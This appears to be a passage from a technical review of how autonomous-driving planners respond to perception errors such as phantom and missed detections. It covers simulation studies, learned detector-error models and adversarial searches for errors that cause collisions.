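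Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs. Of the phantoms that triggered braking, 72.6 per cent lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The braking caused no collisions, but in 38.7 per cent of the affected runs the headway dropped below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. Detections that flickered from frame to frame made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4 per cent of runs, and in 61.2 per cent when another car had just cut in.

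Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards to the controllers without changing perception:

- Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent.
- Limiting how fast the braking command could change stopped the oscillation in 78.5 per cent of affected runs.
- Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut highway collisions after a missed detection from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent, and lengthened journeys by 6.8 per cent.

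The three-frame rule suits the brief phantoms in this test but, as explained earlier, does little against persistent ones. The cautious fallback needs a warning sign, such as a car flickering in and out of the object list, so a car that perception never reports won't trigger it.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The shortest time to collision in any run without errors was 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking, which requires a time to collision below 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1 per cent of those runs. The paper also says in one place that peak braking without errors was at most 6.0 m/s², and in another that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8 per cent of cases. The percentages are therefore best treated as approximate.

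Phantoms did cause crashes in simulations of self-driving cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 of these simulations, 9,661 with errors inserted between perception and control. Missed detections and phantoms both significantly raised the odds of a collision with crossing traffic.

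*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share their perception data, one of which sends false data. The attacker shifts the reported positions of other vehicles sideways, which can act like a missed detection or a phantom. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the victim car, which received the false data, used learned perception and prediction with adaptive cruise control. When the attacker made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane, the victim braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads. When the attacker made a stopped car in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

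### Editing the object list of a learned planner

Apollo's planner, emergency braking and cruise control follow written rules, whereas PlanT 2.0 learned its reactions by imitating an expert. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones behind a roadworks sign in its lane, PlanT 2.0 ignored the sign. It swerved for a roadworks site that they had moved into the opposite lane, and it also changed its path for a site beside the road. The only static objects in the object lists it trained on came from roadworks, and the expert always drove around them in much the same way, so PlanT 2.0 could copy the expert just by reacting to the cones.

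PlanT 2.0 also brakes for events that have not happened. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The plan covers the next two seconds, and the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so the planner learned to slow down before the parked car moved. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the ego vehicle towards the parked car by hand and recomputed the plan at each distance. The planned speed fell as it should until the ego vehicle was about six metres away. At shorter distances, the planned speed was 36 km/h, which would have caused a collision. The early braking makes such unfamiliar positions more likely, because CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to decide when the parked car pulls out. The researchers write that the planner may brake at random in other scenes because it has picked up a misleading cue.

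The cone experiment closely resembles a missed detection. PlanT 2.0 receives only the list of objects, so its plan is the same whether the cones are missing from the road or only from the list. The edited scene therefore shows what the planner would do at that moment if a detector found the sign and missed the cones. The resemblance to phantoms is weaker, because every entry in the list is correct when the planner swerves for roadworks in another lane. The error comes from the planner, so a better detector would not prevent it, though another driver might think the car had reacted to a phantom.

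The edits also lack most of what makes a real detection error hard to handle. Each edit lasts a single planning step, so no tracker fills the gap and the car never gets closer to the missing object. A real detector would probably miss some of the cones some of the time, depending on distance and light, rather than all of them at once.

PlanT 2.0 has one long-lasting missed detection by design. In the simulator, a car may wait for a pedestrian to cross while the pedestrian waits for the car to come closer. To avoid this deadlock, the input list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, so a person who stops in the road is missing from the list until they move again.

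### The same edits in closed loop

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a closed-loop follow-up by the same team, uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ in one deliberate change. The team tested seven learned models with three random seeds each and scored them from 0 to 100 on a combination of driving quality and success rate.

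Removing the cones but leaving the large warning sign cut PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. TransFuser++, an end-to-end model with cameras and lidar, relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo, a vision-language model with a single camera, fell only from 76 to 56. A detector error that is harmless for one planner can therefore be disastrous for another. The benchmark's 100 pairs cover 17 scenario types, or about six pairs per type, so these scores come from a handful of routes.

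In these tests, the cones were missing from the simulated road itself for the whole approach. For PlanT 2.0, this is equivalent to a detector that never reports them, so these are among the few closed-loop tests of a learned planner with a persistent error.

Other routes required the car to stop and wait because trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. PlanT 2.0 received the true position of every obstacle, but its score fell by 69.5 per cent. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7 per cent. In one example, it correctly detected the vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed.

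The models also reacted to things that were not in their way. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a mailbox on the centre line, although it could have passed the mailbox without leaving its lane. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. It slowed down to follow it but still hit the pedestrians in 87 per cent of these scenarios.

The four best models lost only 7.2 per cent on average on routes where the car had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Most also ignored irrelevant objects fairly well. A rule-based planner with access to the true scene lost less than 2 per cent over all routes, so the routes are drivable, although Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover them.

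Removing objects can make a learned policy drive worse, even when it makes the road easier. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that randomly removed some of the surrounding vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. Policies trained by imitation then left the road more often and made less progress. They apparently used other vehicles as a guide to where to drive, so losing a car from the input could affect the steering even if that car was not in the way.

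*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) inserted both kinds of error into a learned planner's input, with little effect. It deleted a random share of traffic elements, such as traffic lights, or added false ones before the planner ran on a benchmark of recorded drives, and performance declined only gradually. Random deletions across many scenes are weak evidence of how the planner would behave if it lost the one red light that matters for several seconds.

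### Adding and removing objects in camera images

End-to-end models have no object list to edit, so researchers change the images instead. A crude edit, such as a black patch over a pedestrian, adds a strange object that can itself change the plan. *What Do They See?* (2026) therefore fills the gap with realistic background, so that any change in the plan comes from removing the object. Yang and colleagues, whose pedestrian-removal test appeared earlier, tested how well this works. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. Pasting similar patches onto empty road shifted the plans 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did.

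The same study also compared removing the pedestrian with darkening the image to look like night, an edit that should not have mattered. Removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than darkening the image did in only 4 to 23 per cent of scenes, depending on the policy. Even when the removal changed the plan noticeably, the direction of the change was close to random. The plan made with the pedestrian visible kept further away from the pedestrian in 43 of these cases and came closer in 42. All of these tests were open-loop.

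Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest closed-loop evidence in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which builds on a model trained on images and text and writes out its reasoning before it outputs a driving plan. In a simulator that reconstructs real drives, they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in the ego lane and let the model replan as it approached. Over 24 pairs of runs, the rate of front collisions rose from about one in four without the added car to about four in five with it. At the points where stopping mattered, it required only gentle braking, at most 1.4 m/s².

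An inserted car might look unnatural, so Cercola and colleagues ran a stricter test with a car that was already in the recording. In one version the car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped. In 24 scenes the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car, and it hit the car in 13 of them. It never hit the car that drove on. The model slowed by about 2 m/s when the car stopped, but that wasn't enough to prevent the collisions.

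To find the cause, they compared simulated scenes with and without an obstacle. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal image representation whether the obstacle was there, with almost no mistakes. The representation therefore included the obstacle, but this had little effect on the model's plan. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed the planned speed and distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. This looks like the reliance on past motion described in research on causal confusion. The model's written reasoning also had little effect on the plan. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of written reasons that called for a stop from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

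By the plan-based definition given earlier, these are missed detections that last for the whole approach, even though the model's internal representation contains the obstacle. The failure does not seem to be limited to one model. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a different vision-language-action policy, built for a closed-loop driving competition. In preliminary runs without inserted errors, that policy lost most of its points through collisions, mainly with slower or stationary vehicles ahead that its plan did not brake for.

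Collision counts alone can't distinguish a model that ignores an obstacle from one that brakes too late, so *ReactBench-AD* (2026) measures how the model reacts. It inserts a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into real scenes and compares each plan with the one for the unedited scene. The Alpamayo-1.5 results show why measuring the reaction is useful, because a model that slows by 2 m/s may need a different remedy from one that doesn't react at all.

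### Cause, frequency and duration

All these experiments are strong because they compare matched pairs of runs. If two runs differ only in one deleted or added object, that object caused any difference in driving, apart from random variation between runs. The comparison requires a run without the error. Without such a run, Piazzoni and colleagues would have blamed position noise for Apollo's failure with the standing pedestrian.

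Deleting one object at a time can still be misleading. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two objects that each require hard braking. Removing either one changes nothing, so single deletions would make both seem irrelevant, but losing both could cause a crash. Adding objects can mislead in a similar way, because once the car is braking as hard as it can, another object can't make it brake harder.

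Pham Cong and colleagues place a hypothetical object at each point of a grid around the car and map where it would change the planner's action. For their rule-based braking controller, these points form a corridor ahead of the car, and its length depends on the car's speed. The map shows where an unseen object would change the driving, but not how likely such an object is to be there.

The same limit applies to every error chosen by hand. The 27.3 per cent collision rate in the tests by Ganiuly and colleagues applies only to runs in which the car ahead disappeared. It would mean a crash about every 370 hours of highway driving if such dropouts happened once in 100 hours, but about every 370,000 hours if they happened once in 100,000. The collision rate also depends on when the dropouts occur. Real detectors lose distant objects more often than near ones, so removing the car ahead at random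 distances may produce too many dangerous dropouts at close range.

These experiments also leave largely unmeasured how the duration of an error affects learned planners. Piazzoni and colleagues systematically varied the length of detection gaps, but they tested a hand-engineered planner. The edits to PlanT 2.0's input lasted either a single planning step or the whole approach, so they do not show how many seconds the planner could tolerate the car ahead being missing from its input.

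## Error models learned from real detectors

Researchers can test how a planner responds to errors they choose by hand, but they have to guess which errors a detector would make. To learn an error model from data instead, they run a detector on recorded drives in which people have labelled the objects, then train a second model to predict the detector's output from the labels. The second model needs no images or lidar data, so a tester can create a new scene by drawing boxes on a map.

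### Patterns that random noise leaves out

The simplest alternative is to shift every true box by a random amount and delete some boxes at the detector's average miss rate. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) describes two patterns in real errors that such noise can't produce. Camera-based detectors often report one object several times, at different distances along the same line of sight. The extra boxes are phantoms, and if the object is a car in the ego lane, one of them can lie between it and the ego vehicle. Detectors also make correlated errors across groups of objects, for instance in the headings of a row of parked cars.

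Missed detections follow a pattern too, becoming more common with distance. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, measured how often CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, missed vehicles in the nuScenes recordings. It missed 3.1 per cent of vehicles within 10 metres, 22.6 per cent between 20 and 30 metres, and 64.7 per cent between 40 and 50 metres. These misses include vehicles hidden behind others and vehicles whose reported box was badly misplaced. Each badly misplaced box also counts as a phantom.

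MIDAR is a learned model that predicts whether the CenterPoint detector would report a given vehicle. It bases the prediction on which other vehicles block the view of that vehicle and roughly how many laser rays reach it. Given one vehicle that CenterPoint detected and one that it missed, MIDAR scores the detected vehicle as the more likely to be reported about 86 per cent of the time on nuScenes.

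Zhu and Feng then compared MIDAR with a model that missed vehicles at random, at the correct rate for each distance. In a traffic simulation, 3 per cent of the cars were self-driving and reported the vehicles they detected to a traffic light, which adjusted its timing. The average delay per vehicle was 58 seconds with perfect detection, 64 seconds with random misses and 77 seconds with MIDAR. Zhu and Feng attribute the difference to persistence. A random miss usually ends in the next frame, but a truck in front of a self-driving car hides the same stretch of road for as long as it stays there.

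The traffic simulator produced no lidar data, so this test could not include the real detector, CenterPoint. In a second test that did include it, MIDAR came much closer to CenterPoint's results than random misses did. That test reconstructed the paths of vehicles on a simulated highway from partial observations. The average position error was 1.525 with CenterPoint, 1.522 with MIDAR and 1.372 with random misses, so random misses made perception look better than it was. Neither test involved a driving policy.

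MIDAR generates no phantoms. Zhu and Feng justify this by saying that phantoms are rare, although their nuScenes data contain 2.65 phantoms per frame, compared with 3.30 misses. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) suggests that the omission matters. It fed the errors of two detectors, one needing more compute than the other, to the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in an open-loop test on 1,440 recorded moments. The errors changed the planner's safety score at 45 moments, but at only 6 when phantoms were excluded.

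The detectors kept 5.4 and 7.7 of the roughly 18.5 objects in view, so the planner hardly reacted to losing most of its objects. This fits Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's finding that few objects affect the plan. However, the test gave every phantom a speed of zero, which may have made them more disruptive than real phantoms.

### Collisions that perfect inputs hide

In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at Uber's self-driving division built ContextNoise, an early learned error model. It was meant to imitate PnPNet, a system that detects objects in lidar data and predicts where each will be over the next three seconds. ContextNoise takes overhead images of the scene that show the map, the objects' true bounding boxes over time and the areas hidden from the ego vehicle. It can output a box at any point in the image,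 so it can produce phantoms as well as misses.

They first checked how closely each kind of simulated output matched PnPNet's real output for cars in nuScenes. Perfect boxes scored an average precision of 51.5 per cent and ContextNoise 72.2 per cent. Simple random noise scored only 4.9 per cent, and noise fitted to the detector's overall error statistics scored 12.8 per cent. Adding noise without regard to the scene was worse than adding none because it moved and deleted the wrong boxes.

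The more important test used two planners, the learned planner PLT and a rule-based cruise control, on 1,000 recorded drives. Wong and colleagues noted which drives led to a collision when each planner used PnPNet's real output, then checked whether the same collisions occurred with simulated output. With perfect inputs, PLT repeated only 58.2 per cent of these collisions, so a conventional simulation would have missed about four in ten. With ContextNoise, it repeated 74.3 per cent.

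Simple random noise reproduced even more of PLT's collisions, 92.7 per cent, but it also caused many that did not occur with the real system. The paper's figures imply roughly 170 false alarms for every 100 real collisions, compared with about 14 for ContextNoise. A planner that fails a test with random noise may therefore be safe with the real detector.

For the cruise control, the paper reports that perfect inputs reproduced 32.4 per cent of the collisions and ContextNoise reproduced 74.1 per cent. The 32.4 per cent figure is doubtful because the paper also gives 52.9 per cent for a stricter measure, which can never be the higher of the two. On a separate set of drives, perfect inputs reproduced 53.3 per cent and ContextNoise 82.3 per cent, so the improvement itself is not in doubt.

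Both planners were tested open-loop, on single three-second plans. The collisions illustrated in the paper came from wrong predictions of where a detected vehicle or pedestrian would go, not from missed objects. ContextNoise did imitate misses, including one case in which PnPNet reported partly hidden pedestrians as a parked vehicle, but the collision counts do not separate collisions caused by misses from those caused by wrong predictions.

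In *Perception Imitation*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained error models to imitate three lidar detectors, then used these models to train planners in closed loop in CARLA. The planners were trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from rewards instead of copying an expert. The ego vehicle had to drive around a ring road with obstacles at least 30 metres apart, and the reward was the distance it travelled before a collision.

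Every planner then drove 500 test runs with the real detector's output. Planners trained on perfect boxes scored 209 to 217, depending on the detector, and those trained on real detector output scored 267 to 290. Planners trained on imitated output scored in between, at 237, 247 and 271. For two detectors, training on imitated errors gave a little under half the benefit of training on real ones, and for CenterPoint it gave nearly all of it.

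These results show that a learned error model can capture errors that matter for driving. But they don't show how the planners handled long-lasting errors, because the error model works on one frame at a time and Ju and colleagues did not measure how long its misses lasted. The paper also doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

### How EMPERROR imitates a detector

ContextNoise and the model by Ju and colleagues give a single output for each scene. A real detector can respond differently to two scenes with identical boxes and maps, for example because the light differs. EMPERROR can therefore generate many sets of detections for one scene. If S is the true state of the objects, M the map and B the set of boxes that the detector reports, it models

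P(B | S, M) = ∫ P(B | S, M, Z) P(Z | S, M) dZ.

Z is a set of *latent variables*, hidden numbers that describe the pattern of errors. The formula averages the probability of an output over all error patterns, weighted by how likely each pattern is in that scene.

The model starts with a list of queries, each representing one possible detection. For each real object, it fills one query with the object's position, size, heading, motion and class. If that query ends up with a low confidence score, the object is missed. Another 128 queries belong to no real object and start from values learned in training. They let the model produce phantoms, including duplicates of real objects.

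All the queries then pass through a *transformer*, a type of neural network that lets each query use information from the others and from the map, so one car's error can depend on the cars around it. For each query, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for a latent variable of 32 numbers. A second network, the decoder, turns latent values into boxes with speeds and confidence scores.

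To train the model, Hanselmann and colleagues ran each detector on drives not used to train that detector. During training only, an extra network also received the detector's real output and inferred latent values that could explain it. The decoder learned to rebuild the real output from these values. A penalty kept the values close to those the model would predict from the scene alone, because the scene is its only input after training. The usual form of this penalty sometimes left the latent variables with a very wide range, which would have let a search reach implausible errors, so the researchers chose a variant that discourages this.

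They imitated three camera-based detectors: DETR3D, which uses images from a single moment, and BEVFormer and StreamPETR, which also use earlier images. For comparison, they built simpler models that treat each object separately and cannot produce phantoms. These models resemble the error models in earlier stress tests, such as *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*.

Each number in the table measures how far an imitation was from the real detector. It is the gap between their curves, which show how precision or another property changes as the confidence threshold falls, so lower is better. The first number in each cell is the best result from any simpler model, and the second is EMPERROR's.

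| Detector | Precision | Position error | Speed error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.052 / 0.038 | 0.116 / 0.053 | 0.204 / 0.133 | 0.059 / 0.060 |
| BEVFormer | 0.068 / 0.046 | 0.142 / 0.069 | 0.145 / 0.044 | 0.061 / 0.069 |
| StreamPETR | 0.066 / 0.056 | 0.122 / 0.109 | 0.089 / 0.046 | 0.088 / 0.087 |

EMPERROR was closer to the detector than the simpler models were in precision, position and speed in every case. The paper's figures show no real gain in heading, although it claims improvements in all measures. Much of the advantage comes from the spare queries. When Hanselmann and colleagues removed them, the gaps for DETR3D rose to 0.051 in precision and 0.115 in position, about the same as for the best simpler models.

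These measures pool detections from many separate frames, so they do not check whether the simulated misses last as long as the detector's.

### A search for plausible errors that cause a collision

Hanselmann and colleagues used EMPERROR to stress-test a planner trained by imitation. The planner takes the detected boxes, the map, the ego vehicle's speed and a command to turn or go straight, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. They trained a separate version on each detector's real output, so ordinary detection errors were already part of its training.

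The test looks for the latent values that do the most harm in a given scene:

1. EMPERROR calculates the mean and standard deviation of every latent variable, and the search starts with all of them at their means, which gives the most likely errors.
2. The decoder produces a set of boxes, and the planner makes a plan from them.
3. The search measures the smallest distance between the planned path and the true position of any other object over the three seconds. Because every part of the chain is differentiable, it can calculate how a small change in each latent value would alter this distance.
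4. It moves the latent values a small step in the direction that brings the plan closer to the object, with a penalty for unlikely values. Any value more than κ standard deviations from its mean goes back to that limit.
5. If the plan now overlaps an object, the search has found a collision. Otherwise it repeats the last three steps, up to 100 times.

Each scene gets up to five attempts, and each new attempt excludes the object that the previous one targeted. The planner and the true scene stay the same, and only the simulated detections change.

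| Detector | Real detections | Most likely simulated errors | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The table gives the share of scenes in which the plan led to a collision. Before the search, simulated errors and real detections produced similar collision rates and similar average distances between the plans and the human driver's route. This supports using EMPERROR in place of the detectors.

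The paper's main result is an increase in collisions of up to 85 per cent. The largest increase was for BEVFormer at κ = 3, where the collision rate rose from 3.36 to 6.20 per cent, or 2.84 percentage points. The other two detectors' rates rose by 2.32 and 2.70 points. The search therefore turned a safe plan into a collision in about one scene in 40. It found no collision in nearly 94 per cent of scenes, though a search that follows gradients from one starting point can miss errors.

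The rates don't estimate how often the car would crash, since the search picks the worst errors it can find. The main dispute is over how plausible those errors are. A single number falls three or more standard deviations from its mean about once in 370 draws, but the limit at κ = 3 would allow all 32 numbers for every object to be that far out at once. The penalty for unlikely values makes the search less likely to choose such combinations.

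Hanselmann and colleagues also compared the errors in successful attacks with DETR3D's real errors on the same drives. The simulated errors were similar in size or smaller, so the planner failed without unusually large errors. The comparison doesn't show how often a detector would produce that combination of errors. At κ = 1, with a much tighter limit, the collision rate still rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

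### Sudden braking and unwarranted acceleration

The search changed the planned speed more than the path. In some scenes the planner accelerated without good reason, and in others it braked suddenly. Some of these changes happened in stationary traffic, where a car that starts to move at the wrong moment soon reaches the one in front.

Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner learned a bias towards driving straight ahead, which cars do most of the time in the training data. If so, errors in the input would mainly change the car's speed and rarely its steering. They did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by training the planner on data with more turns and repeating the search.

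The test may overcount collisions caused by braking, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. If the plan brakes and the car behind does not, the test counts a collision that an alert driver might have avoided. This is less of a problem when the plan accelerates into a car ahead. EMPERROR can lower an object's score until the object disappears, raise the score of a phantom or move a box by a few metres, and the published collision rates do not show which of these errors caused the collisions.

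The test was open-loop and used one prototype planner, with one set of detections for each plan. It scored each three-second plan as though the car would follow it to the end, which leaves out later corrections and the harm that builds up when an error persists. The result is evidence that a learned planner can fail on plausible errors even after training on its detector's output, but the test did not measure how long such errors must last to cause a crash.

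### Errors that continue over time

Simulating errors over a sequence of frames also requires a rule for how errors in one frame affect the next. With EMPERROR, a tester could draw new latent values in every frame. Errors that depend on the scene, such as those caused by a truck blocking the view, would persist, but random errors would come and go between frames, and a tracker would fill in many of the resulting misses. If the tester instead kept the latent values fixed, a miss might last as long as the scene stayed much the same. Training on single frames gives no reason to prefer either method.

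As the earlier comparison showed, independent and correlated misses can produce very different dropouts at the same miss rate. An error model therefore has to learn from sequences of frames.

*Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 review, describes learned models that estimate a sensor's position error at one moment from its error the moment before. One model combines a *recurrent neural network*, which carries information from step to step, with a *generative adversarial network*, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated errors from real ones. This model can reproduce errors that drift slowly over a long period.

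According to Piazzoni and colleagues, this model and an earlier one based on hidden states generate errors in properties such as location and size. Both apply only to objects that are still in the list. To generate dropouts, a model would also have to learn when a detector loses an object and when it finds the object again. Piazzoni and colleagues' hand-made error model has this structure, but the researchers set the durations themselves. Fitting the durations to a detector would require recordings with labels at short intervals. The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, which is too coarse to measure short dropouts but adequate for those that outlast a tracker's one-second memory.

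### Real detectors in the loop

A test can also run the real detector, so that its errors last as long as they naturally would. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed the output of three detectors to PDM-Closed and to the learned Diffusion Planner. Each planner drove for 16 seconds in closed loop and replanned every half second, while other road users followed their recorded paths. An adjustment that improved the detectors raised PDM-Closed's success rate with all three, mainly by preventing collisions, and the Diffusion Planner's with two.

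Even when it received the true objects within the cameras' view, the Diffusion Planner succeeded in only 56.8 per cent of cases, compared with 89.7 per cent for PDM-Closed. Many of its failures with a real detector would therefore have happened without any detection error. The test did not vary how long the errors lasted, so it can't separate the effect of a long dropout from that of many short ones.

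End-to-end models pose a further problem for error models because their planners use internal features as well as boxes. EMPERROR generates only boxes, and Hanselmann and colleagues leave internal features for future work. Look (2026) avoided the problem in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* by keeping UniAD's perception and replacing its learned planner with sixteen conventional ones. The tests ran in closed loop in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives.

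Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best of them searched for a path around obstacles and then optimised the trajectory. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, it hit that car 13 times, while UniAD's planner hit it 31 times. Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, which does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the best conventional planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. The attribution is reasonable but not conclusive, because the two planners took different paths and so the perception system received different images. In another 131 scenarios, both planners hit a car. Look could not determine whether perception or planning caused those crashes, because neither planner was run with the true boxes.

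## Searching for the smallest error that causes a collision

Hanselmann and colleagues search by following gradients, which works only if every step from the simulated errors to the plan is differentiable. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the company Five AI describe a search that only has to run the planner and check whether the car crashes. They ask how good a perception record can look and still cause a crash.

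A perception record is the whole sequence of objects that perception reports during a drive. Let y be the true sequence, ŷ the reported one, m a detector score such as NDS, and r a measure of the resulting drive that is negative if the car breaks a rule, for instance by colliding. The task is to

maximise m(ŷ, y) such that r < 0.

A higher score means a smaller error, at least as the score measures it. The search cannot check every possible record. The true maximum is at least as high as the score of any record found to cause a crash, and a better search might find a record with a higher score. The records can contain missed detections and errors in position and heading, but no phantoms.

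### From a whole missed track to a few missed frames

Sadeghi and colleagues start with the crudest error, deleting one object from the planner's input for a whole run. They repeat this for each object in the scene. If deleting an object doesn't cause a crash, the search ignores that object from then on.

For each remaining object, they shorten the dropout by *bisection*, which repeatedly halves the range that must contain a threshold. They first look for the latest start that still causes a crash when the object stays missing until the end of the run. Then they keep that start and look for the earliest end that still causes a crash.

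In an example with invented times, the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car during a 16-second run and crashes if perception never reports that car.

- **Start of the dropout:** If the car goes missing at 8 seconds, the ego vehicle crashes. If it goes missing at 12, 10, 9 or 8.5 seconds, the turn is safe. To the nearest half second, the latest harmful start is 8 seconds.
- **End of the dropout:** With the start fixed at 8 seconds, a dropout that ends at 12 seconds causes a crash, one that ends at 10 doesn't, one that ends at 11 does, and one that ends at 10.5 doesn't. The earliest harmful end is 11 seconds.

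Nine runs have reduced the error to a three-second dropout. If the tracker keeps the car in its output for one second after detections stop, the car is missing from the planner's input for only two of those three seconds. Trying every pair of start and end times on the same half-second grid would have taken 528 runs.

The search finds a short harmful dropout but not necessarily the shortest, because it never goes back to try an earlier start. Bisection also assumes that a longer dropout is never safer, which can be false. A car that never detects the oncoming vehicle may clear the junction before that vehicle arrives, while a car that detects it late may stop in its path. The assumption is even riskier for a learned planner such as PlanT 2.0, which responded correctly to a parked car at a distance but not close up.

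A random search then refines the dropout. Each step restores the detections in a random part of the gap, gives them small errors in position and heading, and recalculates the score. If the score has improved, the simulation runs again, and the search keeps the change only if the car still crashes. The search starts from a crash because the car tolerates most small errors, so nearly every step from correct perception would end in a safe drive. The idea comes from an attack on image classifiers that starts with a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

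### A score that penalises long misses

The search can only be as good as its score. NDS ignores whether misses are scattered or consecutive, so Sadeghi and colleagues added a second score that penalises the long misses a tracker can't smooth over:

NDS-t = (NDS + 1 − L)/2,

where L is the longest unbroken miss of any object, as a fraction of that object's track. Suppose a car is in view for 200 frames, the detector misses it in 20, and NDS is 0.90. If the misses are all isolated, L is 0.005 and NDS-t is about 0.95. If they come in one run, L is 0.1 and NDS-t is 0.90.

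One weakness of NDS-t is that its penalty depends on the fraction of an object's time in view that it goes undetected, not on the number of seconds. With the same NDS of 0.90, a two-second dropout gives an NDS-t of 0.70 if the car is in view for four seconds and 0.93 if it is in view for a minute, although the danger may be identical. Like NDS, NDS-t does not account for where the missed object is.

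### How few missed frames were enough

Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in CARLA, neither of them learned. One computes a trajectory by numerical optimisation. The other follows a fixed path and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. Only the ego vehicle reacted to what happened in these tests.

To make the system realistic, they trained a small error model on the output of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. They then tuned the system until it completed each scenario without a collision under 100 random samples from the error model. This is a modest standard, since a system that crashed on 3 per cent of samples would still pass about one time in twenty.

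The table gives the missed and detected frames in the crashing records, with the mean position error in brackets where the random search added one.

| Scenario | Planner | After bisection | Refined for NDS | Refined for NDS-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car at constant speed | Car-following formula | 172 / 293 | 148 / 327 (0.06 m) | 63 / 410 (0.55 m) |
| Following a car that overtakes a stationary one | Car-following formula | 69 / 613 | 67 / 615 (0.00 m) | 35 / 674 (0.05 m) |
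| Overtaking a stationary car with oncoming traffic | Optimisation | 63 / 278 | 22 / 706 (0.10 m) | 2 / 339 (0.21 m) |
| Right turn | Optimisation | 70 / 747 | 27 / 600 (0.02 m) | 6 / 807 (0.14 m) |
| Left turn across traffic | Optimisation | 48 / 330 | 1 / 389 (0.06 m) | 1 / 383 (0.12 m) |

The percentages in the paper's text are about ten times too small, so the counts are more reliable. For the right turn, 6 missed frames out of 813 is 0.74 per cent, but the text gives 0.074 per cent. The NDS-t score for the car-following scenario is also doubtful. The paper reports 0.85, but an unbroken miss of 172 frames out of 465 should give about 0.71.

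Most of the records that led to a crash scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's real results on nuScenes. Most of those refined for NDS-t scored better on NDS-t than every real result. A detector can therefore score very well and still make an error that causes one of these planners to crash.

The left turn ended in a crash after one missed frame. Because the tracker has a one-second memory, one missed frame can't remove a car from the planner's input, so the errors in position and heading must have been the main cause. Sadeghi and colleagues observed that the search often attacked the tracker by shifting the reported position progressively over neighbouring frames.

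The mean error can be small even when errors at critical moments are large. If the mean of 0.12 metres covers all 383 detections, it is consistent with an error of 2.3 metres in each of 20 frames and none in the rest. The errors did cluster when the ego vehicle was close to the other car, and the search added almost no error to vehicles that played no part in the collision.

### Why the lead car needed the longest dropout

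A dropout had to last longest to cause a crash when the missed car was directly ahead, even though that car would seem the most dangerous one to miss. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that this scenario is the simplest because the planner only has to adjust its speed.

If the ego vehicle stops detecting a lead car that is moving at constant speed, it won't crash immediately, because it first has to speed up and close the gap. Suppose it follows 20 metres behind at the same speed, accelerates at 1 m/s² once the lane looks clear, and can brake at 6 m/s² when the car reappears. It can still avoid a collision after 5.9 seconds of acceleration, and the tracker's memory adds another second. In a turn across traffic, by contrast, the two vehicles are already on crossing paths, and a wrong decision about who goes first may be impossible to correct a second later.

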